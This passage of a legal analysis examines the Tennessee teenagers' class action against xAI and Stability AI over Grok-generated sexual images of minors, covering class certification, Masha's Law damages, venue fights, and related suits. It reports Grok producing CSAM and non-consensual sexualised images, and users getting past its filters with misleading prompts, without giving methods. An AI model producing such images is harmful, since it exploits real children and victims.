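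**Common questions.** The class members' claims must share at least one important question that has the same answer for everyone. The plaintiffs' lawyers list ten, including what xAI knew about Grok's ability to make CSAM and whether it could have added safeguards. This test should also be easy to pass.

**Typicality.** It is doubtful whether the Tennessee plaintiffs' claims are typical of those of people harmed through Grok itself. If the March theory is right, the same model made everyone's images on the same servers, and Coogler accepted that claims can be typical even when the facts vary somewhat. But the Tennessee plaintiffs would first have to trace their images to xAI through another company's app, and someone whose abuser used Grok directly would not. In *Hanon v. Dataproducts* (1992), the Ninth Circuit held that a plaintiff is not typical if defences unique to her threaten to become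 the focus of the case.

Jane Does 4 and 5 were probably included in response to this weakness. Jane Doe 5 looks like the more typical representative of people harmed through Grok, because Masha's Law may not cover Jane Doe 4. The judge could also create separate subclasses for people harmed through Grok's own products and people harmed through other companies' apps.

The hardest test for a damages class will be predominance, which requires that common questions outweigh individual ones. For the child pornography claims, the result may depend on what xAI had to know. If it only had to know that Grok was making such images in general, the judge could use the company's internal records to decide the question for the whole class. If it had to know about each picture, the judge would have to decide the question separately for each member.

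Pornhub's owners were in a worse position than xAI because their staff reviewed material before it appeared on the websites, and Coogler concluded that their business records could prove knowledge for the whole class. xAI's system allegedly delivered pictures that no employee had seen. The plaintiffs' best evidence of knowledge so far, xAI's report to NCMEC about Jane Doe 4, concerns only one person.

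Members' claims could also differ on whether the picture showed sexually explicit conduct and whether the user made a plain request or worked around safeguards. xAI changed Grok's restrictions several times, so a design that was defective in August 2025 might not have been defective a year later. A judge could limit the class to certain dates, but would find it harder to avoid the need to examine individual pictures.

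In *Mazza v. American Honda* (2012), the Ninth Circuit rejected a nationwide class under California's consumer laws because the laws of the members' home states differed in important ways. The San Jose judge might therefore limit the state-law claims to smaller groups.

The individual questions would be even more prominent in the class against Stability AI, because class members' images may have come from many apps running different versions of the model, including some that other developers had altered.

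The plaintiffs must also show that a class action is better than separate lawsuits. Companies often argue that people with large claims can sue on their own, and $150,000 is a large claim. Coogler thought that victims of child sexual abuse would have little interest in suing separately, because gathering evidence would be intrusive and could make them relive the abuse. That reasoning applies well here, particularly to teenagers who fear that classmates will learn about the pictures.

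As a fallback, the lawyers ask the judge to certify only particular issues. A jury could then decide once whether xAI's safeguards were inadequate, and class members could prove their own injuries later. Such a class seems easier to justify than one seeking damages on every count.

### Finding members without spreading the images

Many members of the class probably don't know they belong to it. Jane Does 2 and 3 learned of their images only because the police told them. If the judge certifies a class for damages, the lawyers will have to give members the best notice practicable. xAI may have an email address for the account that made an image, but the address would usually belong to the abuser.

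The lawyers could advertise and let people come forward. Coogler allowed this in the Pornhub case, reasoning that members could identify themselves and prove their ages when they claimed money, and that the company could then challenge their claims. The Ninth Circuit also held in *Briseno v. ConAgra Foods* (2017) that plaintiffs do not need to show in advance that they have an easy way to identify every member.

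But with $150,000 at stake, the court would need some protection against false claims. Police or NCMEC could confirm the identities of victims they already know and match known files by their hashes.

For other victims, the ordinary photographs may be more useful than the altered ones. If xAI kept the photographs users uploaded, a claimant could provide her copy of the original and software could search for a match among them. Someone would still have to confirm that Grok had turned it into a sexual image, but fewer people would need access to that image.

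The files would have to stay with someone who can lawfully hold them. In the Pornhub case, the Alabama attorney general's office agreed to store potentially illegal images that the parties might need as evidence or to administer claims. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama approved that plan before certifying the class. The San Jose judge would probably need a similar arrangement, whether or not the case proceeds as a class action.

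### What Masha's Law would pay

Masha's Law lets a victim recover a fixed $150,000 without proving the amount of her damages. The lawyers say they intend to prove actual damages and want $150,000 as a minimum.

They are inconsistent about what the $150,000 covers. In one paragraph of the *Class Action Complaint* they call it an amount "per victim". In others they ask for it "per violation", and for distribution and possession they want it from each defendant. The March filing alleges three child pornography crimes by two xAI companies, so the readings give very different totals:

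| How often the $150,000 applies | Each person | Three plaintiffs | 1,000 class members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once per victim | $150,000 | $450,000 | $150 million |
| Once for each of the three crimes | $450,000 | $1.35 million | $450 million |
| Once for each crime and each company | $900,000 | $2.7 million | $900 million |

The totals would be even higher if each image counted as a separate violation. Jane Doe 4's roughly 7,000 images would then bring about $1.05 billion in damages for one crime alone.

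The "per victim" reading is probably right, although the statute mentions neither victims nor violations when it sets the amount. In *Prewett v. Weems* (2014), the Sixth Circuit held that a victim could receive the $150,000 only once, however many violations the defendant had committed. The award in *Boland*, $300,000 for two children, fits that reading. Congress has since reworded the provision without adding "per violation".

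Fixed damages would also help the plaintiffs certify the class. Coogler reasoned that the $150,000 option made damages a common issue in the Pornhub case, and that a formula could calculate damages for many of the remaining claims from factors such as how long a video was public and how many people viewed it.

Not every member could use that option. Members whose childhood photographs were altered after they turned 18 might have to rely on § 2252A(f), which allows compensatory and punitive damages but sets no fixed amount, so they would have to prove their losses. Members whose pictures were sexualised but not sexually explicit would recover nothing under either provision.

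A very large award could face a constitutional challenge. In *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022), which concerned $925 million in damages for automated calls, the Ninth Circuit held that fixed damages can become unconstitutionally excessive when added up across a whole class. xAI would find that argument harder to make, because $150,000 for a serious injury to a child is easier to defend than $500 for an unwanted call.

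The plaintiffs also want their legal costs and punitive damages, which punish a defendant for especially bad conduct. Those have no fixed amount.

### An order to change Grok

The lawyers ask the judge to bar xAI permanently from "the illegal conduct alleged herein". This wording is too vague to enforce, because a federal injunction has to describe what it forbids or requires. A more useful order might make xAI refuse to sexualise photographs of real people, test its filters regularly and let an independent expert check the results.

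A class seeking only an injunction does not have to meet the predominance test. Its members must instead show that xAI treated them all in a way that one order could correct. The lawyers argue that xAI's decision to omit standard safeguards affected everyone alike, which makes this the easiest class to certify.

The plaintiffs must also be at risk of future harm. In the Pornhub case, Coogler accepted a woman's fear that videos of her could reappear on the company's websites at any time. The Tennessee plaintiffs' argument is weaker because an order about Grok could not remove the copies that strangers already have. The plaintiffs would need to show a real risk that someone will use Grok to alter their photographs again. Jane Doe 1 fears that the suspect is still doing this, but the lawyers offer no evidence that he is.

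xAI will probably add that it has already fixed the problem. The share of Grok's images on X that showed people in minimal clothing fell from about half to below 10% by mid-January 2026, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). Researchers also told WIRED that filters introduced since January seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people, as IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported.

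AI Forensics still found Grok Imagine pictures of suspected minors on 19 January, and Virginia's investigators reported inconsistent safeguards in November. A company that voluntarily stops a challenged practice also has to show that it is unlikely to resume it, which is hard when its filters still fail.

An injunction against Stability AI could apply to models it still distributes or releases in future, but it could not change copies people have already downloaded.

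### Publicity, unfair competition and public nuisance

California's right-of-publicity statute lets people sue a company that knowingly uses their likeness in products or advertising without consent. For a minor, a parent or guardian must consent. A victim can recover $750 or her actual damages, whichever is greater, plus the profits from the use. The minimum would be $2,250 for the three Tennessee plaintiffs and $750,000 for 1,000 people.

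The lawyers allege that xAI used the plaintiffs' likenesses to advertise and sell subscriptions, but they do not identify an advertisement that showed any of them. A better argument is that the altered picture was a product that xAI sold. Even then, xAI could say that it did not *knowingly* use the plaintiffs' likenesses because it did not know who they were. The claim is also risky because the statute makes the losing side pay the winner's legal fees.

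The unfair competition claim has a different weakness. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property, and the lawyers describe distress, harassment and loss of privacy but no financial loss. The judge in the California Pornhub case initially dismissed the same kind of claim for that reason, according to Top Class Actions (2023). The plaintiff evidently fixed the problem, since *Judge Certifies Class Of Child Victims In Trafficking Suit Against Pornhub Owners* (Mealey's, 2023) reports that unfair competition was among the claims in the class the court later certified. Jane Doe 2 might be able to do the same if her family paid for her medical help.

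The claim is unlikely to bring in much money. It allows an injunction and restitution (the return of what a company took from the plaintiff), but not ordinary damages. The lawyers want xAI to hand over revenue "wrongfully obtained from them", but the plaintiffs never paid xAI anything. The money came from Grok users or the makers of other apps.

To prove public nuisance, the plaintiffs have to show that xAI unreasonably interfered with a right held by the general public. Their lawyers argue that AI-generated CSAM makes child abuse seem normal, can lead people towards offending and encourages teenagers to make explicit pictures of their classmates. These are harms to society, but the plaintiffs' own injuries come mainly from the invasion of their privacy, which is an individual right. xAI will probably argue that private injuries, however many, do not amount to interference with a public right.

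California also requires private plaintiffs to have suffered a different kind of harm from the general public. The teenagers can easily meet this condition because the pictures show them. Their best precedent is *People v. ConAgra* (2017), in which a state appeals court held companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous. The plaintiffs could compare that to xAI's promotion of Spicy Mode. But public authorities brought the paint case, and the court ordered the companies to pay into a fund for removing the hazard, not to compensate individual children.

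## Related suits, the choice of court and the responsibility of users

By early December 2026, nobody had reported a ruling in the Tennessee case, and it is unclear which judge has it. The plaintiffs filed their complaint on 16 March, together with a motion to relate the case to an earlier one. AI Law Wiki's *Doe v XAI Grok CSAM Class Action 2026* (2026) reports that, as of April, the court had not assigned a judge and xAI had not responded. That account relies partly on a law firm's summary from March, and federal courts usually assign a judge within days, so one almost certainly has the case by now.

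The amended complaint of 7 July is the latest reported filing. xAI would normally have had 14 days to respond to it, and Stability AI 21 days from being served, though companies often get extensions. Both have probably answered by now or asked the judge to dismiss the case, but there are no public reports of a motion to dismiss, or of either company asking to transfer or pause this case.

Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, has already cited the suit in defending his state's nudification ban against xAI, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Judge denies X.AI’s attempt to stop Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). He wrote that five children had brought the suit, although at least two of them are now adults.

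### Why the earlier San Jose case matters

The San Jose court treats two cases as related if they involve substantially the same parties or events and hearing them separately would probably duplicate work or produce conflicting results. The judge with the older case decides whether they are related and, if so, usually takes both. AI Law Wiki does not name the earlier case referred to in the plaintiffs' motion. It is most likely *Doe v. X.AI*, the class action that a South Carolina woman filed in January against the same two xAI companies. Judge P. Casey Pitts is hearing that case.

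The two proposed classes overlap. According to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*, the January plaintiff wanted to represent everyone in the country whom Grok had shown in a sexualised image without consent. Most of the teenagers' proposed class would fit that description. If xAI settled the January case first, class members who did not opt out could lose their claims, including people who were children in the pictures. The original January suit made no claim under Masha's Law, so its lawyers might accept less than those people could win on their own. A single judge hearing both cases could prevent this by appointing separate lawyers for them.

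| Case | Who is suing | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| *Doe 1 v. X.AI*, San Jose | Five people, over altered pictures of them as minors | Amended complaint, 7 July |
| *Doe v. X.AI*, San Jose | Four people, over sexualised images from Grok | Judge refuses to pause or move the case, 28 September |
| *St. Clair v. X.AI*, New York | Ashley St. Clair, over sexualised images from Grok | Judge refuses to delay the move to Texas, July |
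| *X.AI v. St. Clair*, Texas | xAI, for breach of its terms of service | xAI opposes dismissal, August |
| xAI's suit against a user, Texas | xAI, for breach of its terms of service | Complaint, 14 July |
| Training suit, California | A survivor of abuse, for a proposed class | Complaint, August |
| Oregon and Virginia suits | The two states' attorneys general | Complaints, 23 November |

### Whether plaintiffs can stay anonymous

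The January case now has four plaintiffs. Three say that Grok altered photographs of them on X in the first days of January. The fourth is not alleged to be an X user, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. She alleges that someone used Grok to alter pictures of her as a minor, and the results did not appear on X, so her position resembles that of Jane Does 4 and 5.

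All four plaintiffs wanted to use pseudonyms, and xAI objected. Plaintiffs in federal court must normally give their names, but the Ninth Circuit allows an exception when the need for anonymity outweighs the harm to the other side and the public's interest in knowing who is suing. xAI argued that pseudonyms would complicate its interviews with witnesses and raise its costs. It filed a separate motion to make the fourth plaintiff use her real name.

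The court ruled on 30 July that the plaintiffs could remain anonymous. internetcases' *Nudified deepfake victims in suit against xAI can remain anonymous* summarises the reasons. The court found the plaintiffs' fear of retaliation reasonable because people who publicly criticised Grok's deepfakes had often faced harassment. It also found them unusually vulnerable, since anyone who learned their names could use Grok to make more pictures of them or search for the existing ones. The court saw little harm to xAI's defence because the company could still learn their identities privately. KQED reported that Judge Pitts later refused to overturn the order.

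The same reasoning should protect the Tennessee plaintiffs. Federal rules keep minors' full names out of most public filings, which covers Jane Does 2 and 3 while they are under 18. Jane Doe 1 is an adult and needs the court's permission to remain anonymous. She has good grounds, given what she alleges has happened to her photographs. The protection may not last through a trial, though. The court said it could require the January plaintiffs to use their full names at that stage, which might discourage a teenager from going to trial.

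### How terms of service can decide the court

xAI has tried to move several of these suits to Texas. Since November 2024, X's terms of service have required users to bring their disputes in northern Texas, and xAI has a similar clause in its terms for Grok. In *Atlantic Marine v. U.S. District Court* (2013), the Supreme Court told judges to enforce a valid clause of this kind in all but exceptional cases. The parties therefore mostly argue about whether the person suing ever agreed to it.

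Clicking a box marked "I agree" is usually enough to bind a user to a website's terms. Many websites instead display a notice that anyone who continues accepts the terms. Under Ninth Circuit law, that binds the user only if the notice is reasonably conspicuous and the user does something that clearly shows agreement.

In August, Judge Beth Labson Freeman found that Grok's notices failed this test and refused to send to Texas a California man's suit against xAI over the privacy of his conversations with the chatbot. PPC Land's *xai loses texas venue bid* describes the two screens she examined. On the sign-up page, the notice was in grey type at the very bottom, well below the buttons. On the chat page, the text box was in the top third of the screen and the notice was again at the bottom, with links that were not underlined. xAI had called one of the notices "a prominent banner", which the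 judge found dubious. In *Grok’s TOS Formation Failed*, Goldman expects a dispute on appeal over how she distinguished the earlier decisions in xAI's and X's favour.

In *Williams v. X Corp* (2025), one of several such decisions, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Alabama sent a registered X user's case to Texas. In *Anthony Trupia v. X Corp. et al* (2026), the plaintiff did not oppose the move.

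In the January class action, xAI argued that the three X users had each clicked "Got it" twice on a notice about new terms and had kept using their accounts through June. The plaintiffs replied that xAI had produced no screenshots of the sign-up screens and had not specified which user saw which screen. They added that one of them had joined in March 2009, when X's terms did not bind users to later changes. On 28 September, Judge Pitts refused to move the case, Law360 reported. Press coverage does not give his reasons. He may have decided that the users had not agreed to the terms, or that he should not split the case when one plaintiff was not an X user.

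Ashley St. Clair, a public figure who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in New York in January over Grok's pictures of her. She alleges that Grok made some of them from photographs taken when she was 14, according to KTVZ. xAI sued her in Texas the same day, seeking $75,000 because she had not brought her case there.

The New York judge enforced the clause on 23 June. According to PPC Land, St. Clair had conceded that she saw the terms, so she could not make the argument that later worked before Judge Freeman. She asked the federal appeals court in New York to intervene. The judge refused to delay the transfer meanwhile because St. Clair had not shown that she was likely to succeed, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026). Her lawyers call xAI's own suit "jurisdictional bullying", but in August xAI asked the Texas court to let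 the suit continue, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*.

St. Clair's case may work against some members of the teenagers' proposed class. It did not help her that she was a child in some of the original photographs, because she had accepted the terms as an adult. A 30-year-old woman with an X account could face the same problem if Grok altered her childhood pictures. xAI can argue that a judge would also have to decide separately whether the terms bind each member.

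A move to Texas would probably make the suit more expensive and less convenient for the plaintiffs. Eric Goldman, the law professor who commented on Judge Freeman's ruling, told KQED that X's choice of court is "a form of judge shopping". Judge Reed O'Connor, who is hearing xAI's suit against St. Clair, disclosed in 2023 that he owned Tesla stock. But the law in Texas would not be worse for the teenagers on every point, because the federal appeals court that covers the state ruled in *Mecham* against First Amendment protection for morphed images, while the Ninth Circuit has left that question open.

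### People who never used X or Grok

A contract generally binds only the people who agree to it. The man who allegedly made the Tennessee images may have accepted terms from the app's maker, and perhaps from xAI, but he could not give up his victims' choice of court. The photographs came from the victims' social media accounts, but people do not agree to xAI's terms by posting on Instagram.

Courts occasionally hold someone to a contract they never signed, usually because that person is suing to enforce it or has knowingly benefited from it. Neither exception applies to a child whose photograph someone else uploaded. The Tennessee plaintiffs are suing under federal statutes and general duties of care, and they gained nothing from the alleged arrangement between xAI and the app's maker.

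xAI could check whether any of the five plaintiffs happens to have an X or Grok account, which is unclear from public accounts of the case. California lets minors cancel most contracts, so such an account might not bind Jane Doe 2 or 3. The protection has limits, however. In 2012, a federal judge in Illinois held that teenagers could not keep using Facebook while rejecting the part of its terms that fixed the court.

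xAI has also argued that a victim can accept the terms by asking Grok to remove a picture, as Belanger (2026), in *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue*, reported. That is a harsh rule for someone trying to limit the damage. It also has little to do with the Tennessee plaintiffs, who had no reason to ask Grok for anything.

Without a forum-selection clause, xAI would have to show that Texas is clearly more convenient for the parties and witnesses. That would be difficult because X.AI Corp.'s principal address is in Palo Alto, a short drive from the San Jose courthouse.

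### Whether a criminal case could pause the suit

The trafficking claim may be one of the teenagers' weakest, but it could delay the rest of the case. Under 18 U.S.C. § 1595(b), a court must pause a civil trafficking suit while a criminal action "arising out of the same occurrence" is pending, if the plaintiff is the victim in that action. An investigation counts as a criminal action, even if prosecutors have not charged anyone. The pause lasts until the trial court finishes with the criminal case. Congress wanted to keep civil suits from interfering with prosecutions, for example by forcing witnesses to testify early.

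That wording could easily cover the Tennessee plaintiffs. Police investigated the same images and arrested the suspect, and the three teenagers appear to be the victims. xAI would not have to admit that sex trafficking took place, because the rule depends on what the plaintiffs have claimed. The rule also applies to the "civil action", which suggests that the whole suit would stop, not just Count 4.

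The plaintiffs could respond that their case is about how xAI designed and sold its model, while the police are investigating what one man did. This is a reasonable argument about the evidence, but both cases arise from the same pictures. It would be simpler for the plaintiffs to drop the trafficking claim, and they might not lose much by doing so.

Another federal rule, 18 U.S.C. § 3509(k), might still apply. It requires a suit over an injury to a child to wait while a criminal case about the same occurrence is pending, if the child is the victim in that case. The rule does not mention investigations, so it may apply only once there are charges. The law defines a child as someone under 18, which would make the rule harder to use against Jane Doe 1. xAI may have relied on it in the January class action, which did not originally include a trafficking claim. KQED reported only that xAI asked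 for a pause under federal law. Judge Pitts's reasons for refusing are unclear, as are his reasons on Texas.

It is not known whether the Tennessee investigation is still open. If the suspect has pleaded guilty and been sentenced, his case is no reason for delay. The prosecution of Jane Doe 4's stepfather ended with his death. Jane Doe 5's case may be more likely to cause delay, because police charged the man she accuses and nobody has reported the outcome.

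A judge should be reluctant to apply either rule to everyone in a proposed class. xAI says that its reports to NCMEC in 2026 have led to at least 244 arrests. If a prosecution from any one of those arrests could stop a class action for all the victims, the suit might never reach trial. The judge could avoid this by pausing only the claims of people involved in an active criminal case.

### xAI's suit against a user

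xAI set out its view of who is responsible on 14 July 2026, a week after the teenagers' lawyers amended their complaint. It sued a South Carolina man in federal court in Texas, accusing him of using Grok to make CSAM and sexual images of adults. Police had arrested him earlier in the year on charges of sexually exploiting minors. According to Stanciuc, this appears to be the first time an AI company has sued a user over what its own system made.

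The company alleges that he opened several accounts and wrote misleading prompts to get around its safeguards. The complaint calls this "a calculated scheme to weaponize Plaintiff's tool for criminal ends", according to Riverfront Times' *Grok User Taken to Court for Creating CSAM*. xAI wants damages and an order permanently barring him from Grok. Techdirt reports that xAI also wants him to cover its costs if his victims sue, under an indemnity clause in the terms of service.

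xAI's best evidence is its written rules, which prohibit "undressing or nudifying real persons" and sexualising children. It also says it suspended 52,222 accounts and made 73,604 reports to NCMEC in the first half or so of 2026. Those figures show that xAI was enforcing its rules on a large scale by then. They say little about the autumn of 2025, when someone made the Tennessee images. They also have two possible readings, since a large number of suspensions could mean that the safeguards catch many offenders or that many people get past them.

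The lawsuit may never test xAI's account. A man facing criminal charges can refuse to answer questions that might incriminate him, and he may not defend the civil case. If he doesn't, xAI could win by default without having to show how its filters worked or how hard he had to try to get around them.

The indemnity is probably worth little. Few individuals could pay for xAI's defence, let alone a large award to victims. Courts are also suspicious of clauses that make one person pay for another's wrongdoing. Texas, for instance, enforces a clause covering a company's own negligence only if the contract states that coverage specifically and conspicuously. If the Tennessee suspect never accepted xAI's terms, xAI would have to look for a similar promise in its contract with the app's maker, if there was one.

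### Whether the user's guilt clears the company

xAI's claim that a user broke the law is compatible with the teenagers' claim that xAI did too. The indemnity clause itself anticipates that xAI might have to pay victims because of something a user did.

Under California's product law and the federal definition of producing an image, a court does not have to choose between holding the user responsible and holding xAI responsible. For the federal claims, proof that the suspect knew what he was making would neither prove that xAI knew nor clear xAI of liability.

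There is still a fair argument for holding users mainly responsible. Techdirt's Mike Masnick thinks users should generally be liable for what they do with a tool, not the company that supplies it. Users choose the victim and usually know she is a child, and a company that expects to be liable for every misuse may restrict lawful uses too. The argument is strongest when the user had to deceive a carefully built system, and much weaker if an ordinary request was enough, as Jane Doe 4's lawyers suggest it was for her stepfather.

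The user's guilt could have its greatest effect on how much xAI pays. Under a 1986 California ballot measure, each defendant generally pays only its own share of non-economic damages, which include compensation for distress and a damaged reputation. The jury can assign part of the blame to a criminal who is not in court. In *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991), a jury found an attacker 75% responsible for a bar customer's injuries and the bar 20% responsible because of its poor security. The appeals court agreed that the bar owed only its own share of the non-economic damages.

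If a jury valued one teenager's distress at $1 million and found the suspect 70% responsible and xAI 30%, xAI would owe her $300,000, and she would have to try to collect the other $700,000 from the suspect. She could still recover all of her medical costs from xAI. The state rule should not reduce the fixed $150,000 under Masha's Law, which is federal. The California Supreme Court has also held that the rule does not protect defendants who commit intentional wrongs, so xAI could owe the full $1 million if she proved intentional infliction of emotional distress, though that is one of the harder claims to prove.

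### The training suit

In August 2026, a survivor of child sexual abuse filed another proposed class action against xAI in a California federal court. According to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*, the plaintiff alleges that xAI reuses Grok's abusive images as training data, which helps Grok generate more.

AI developers often train new models partly on the output of earlier ones. For instance, they might keep the pictures that users liked and adjust the new model's parameters to make similar pictures more likely. If illegal pictures got into the training data, the model could become better at producing them.

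The teenagers' March complaint contains no comparable account of what xAI did with the images after delivering them. Evidence of reuse would strengthen the possession claim, since xAI would have kept the files deliberately rather than held them briefly on a server. It might also help to prove knowledge if employees had reviewed or labelled the pictures. But an automated system could collect millions of pictures without anyone looking at them, and public summaries of the August suit do not mention any evidence for the allegation. Evidence of reuse would help the Tennessee plaintiffs only if their files had passed through xAI's servers.

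### The Oregon and Virginia suits

The two states that sued on 23 November have avoided many of the teenagers' problems by treating the matter as consumer protection. Duncan (2026) explains in *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* that Oregon accuses the company of promoting X and Grok as safe while failing to stop Grok from making sexualised images without consent, including CSAM. Virginia filed a separate but similar suit, which its attorney general, Jay Jones, described as a case for the millions of Virginians with X accounts. OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) and Rankin also report that the states' main theory is harm to consumers.

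The states therefore do not have to trace any particular image to Grok, prove that xAI knew about it, or persuade a judge to certify a class. A claim about misleading statements is also more likely to survive Section 230, because it concerns the company's own statements. In *Estate of Bride v. Yolo Technologies* (2024), the Ninth Circuit let users sue a messaging app for breaking its promise to unmask and ban bullies, but rejected their claims that the app's design was defective.

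The teenagers cannot easily copy this approach, because they were not misled into using Grok. The approach is also difficult for the states. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, says xAI treated the lack of safeguards as a selling point and promoted it as "spicy mode", so xAI can argue that it did not deceive consumers about the safety of a product it advertised as permissive. The states' best answer is that a customer might expect adult content and still believe the company had blocked sexual images of children and of people who had not consented.

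If the states win, the Tennessee plaintiffs will benefit mostly indirectly. Civil penalties normally go to the state. The main consumer statutes allow up to $25,000 for each wilful violation in Oregon and $2,500 in Virginia. An order to improve Grok's safeguards could give the plaintiffs some of the protection they want from an injunction. The states may also obtain internal documents about what xAI knew in 2025, which the teenagers' lawyers could request in their own case.
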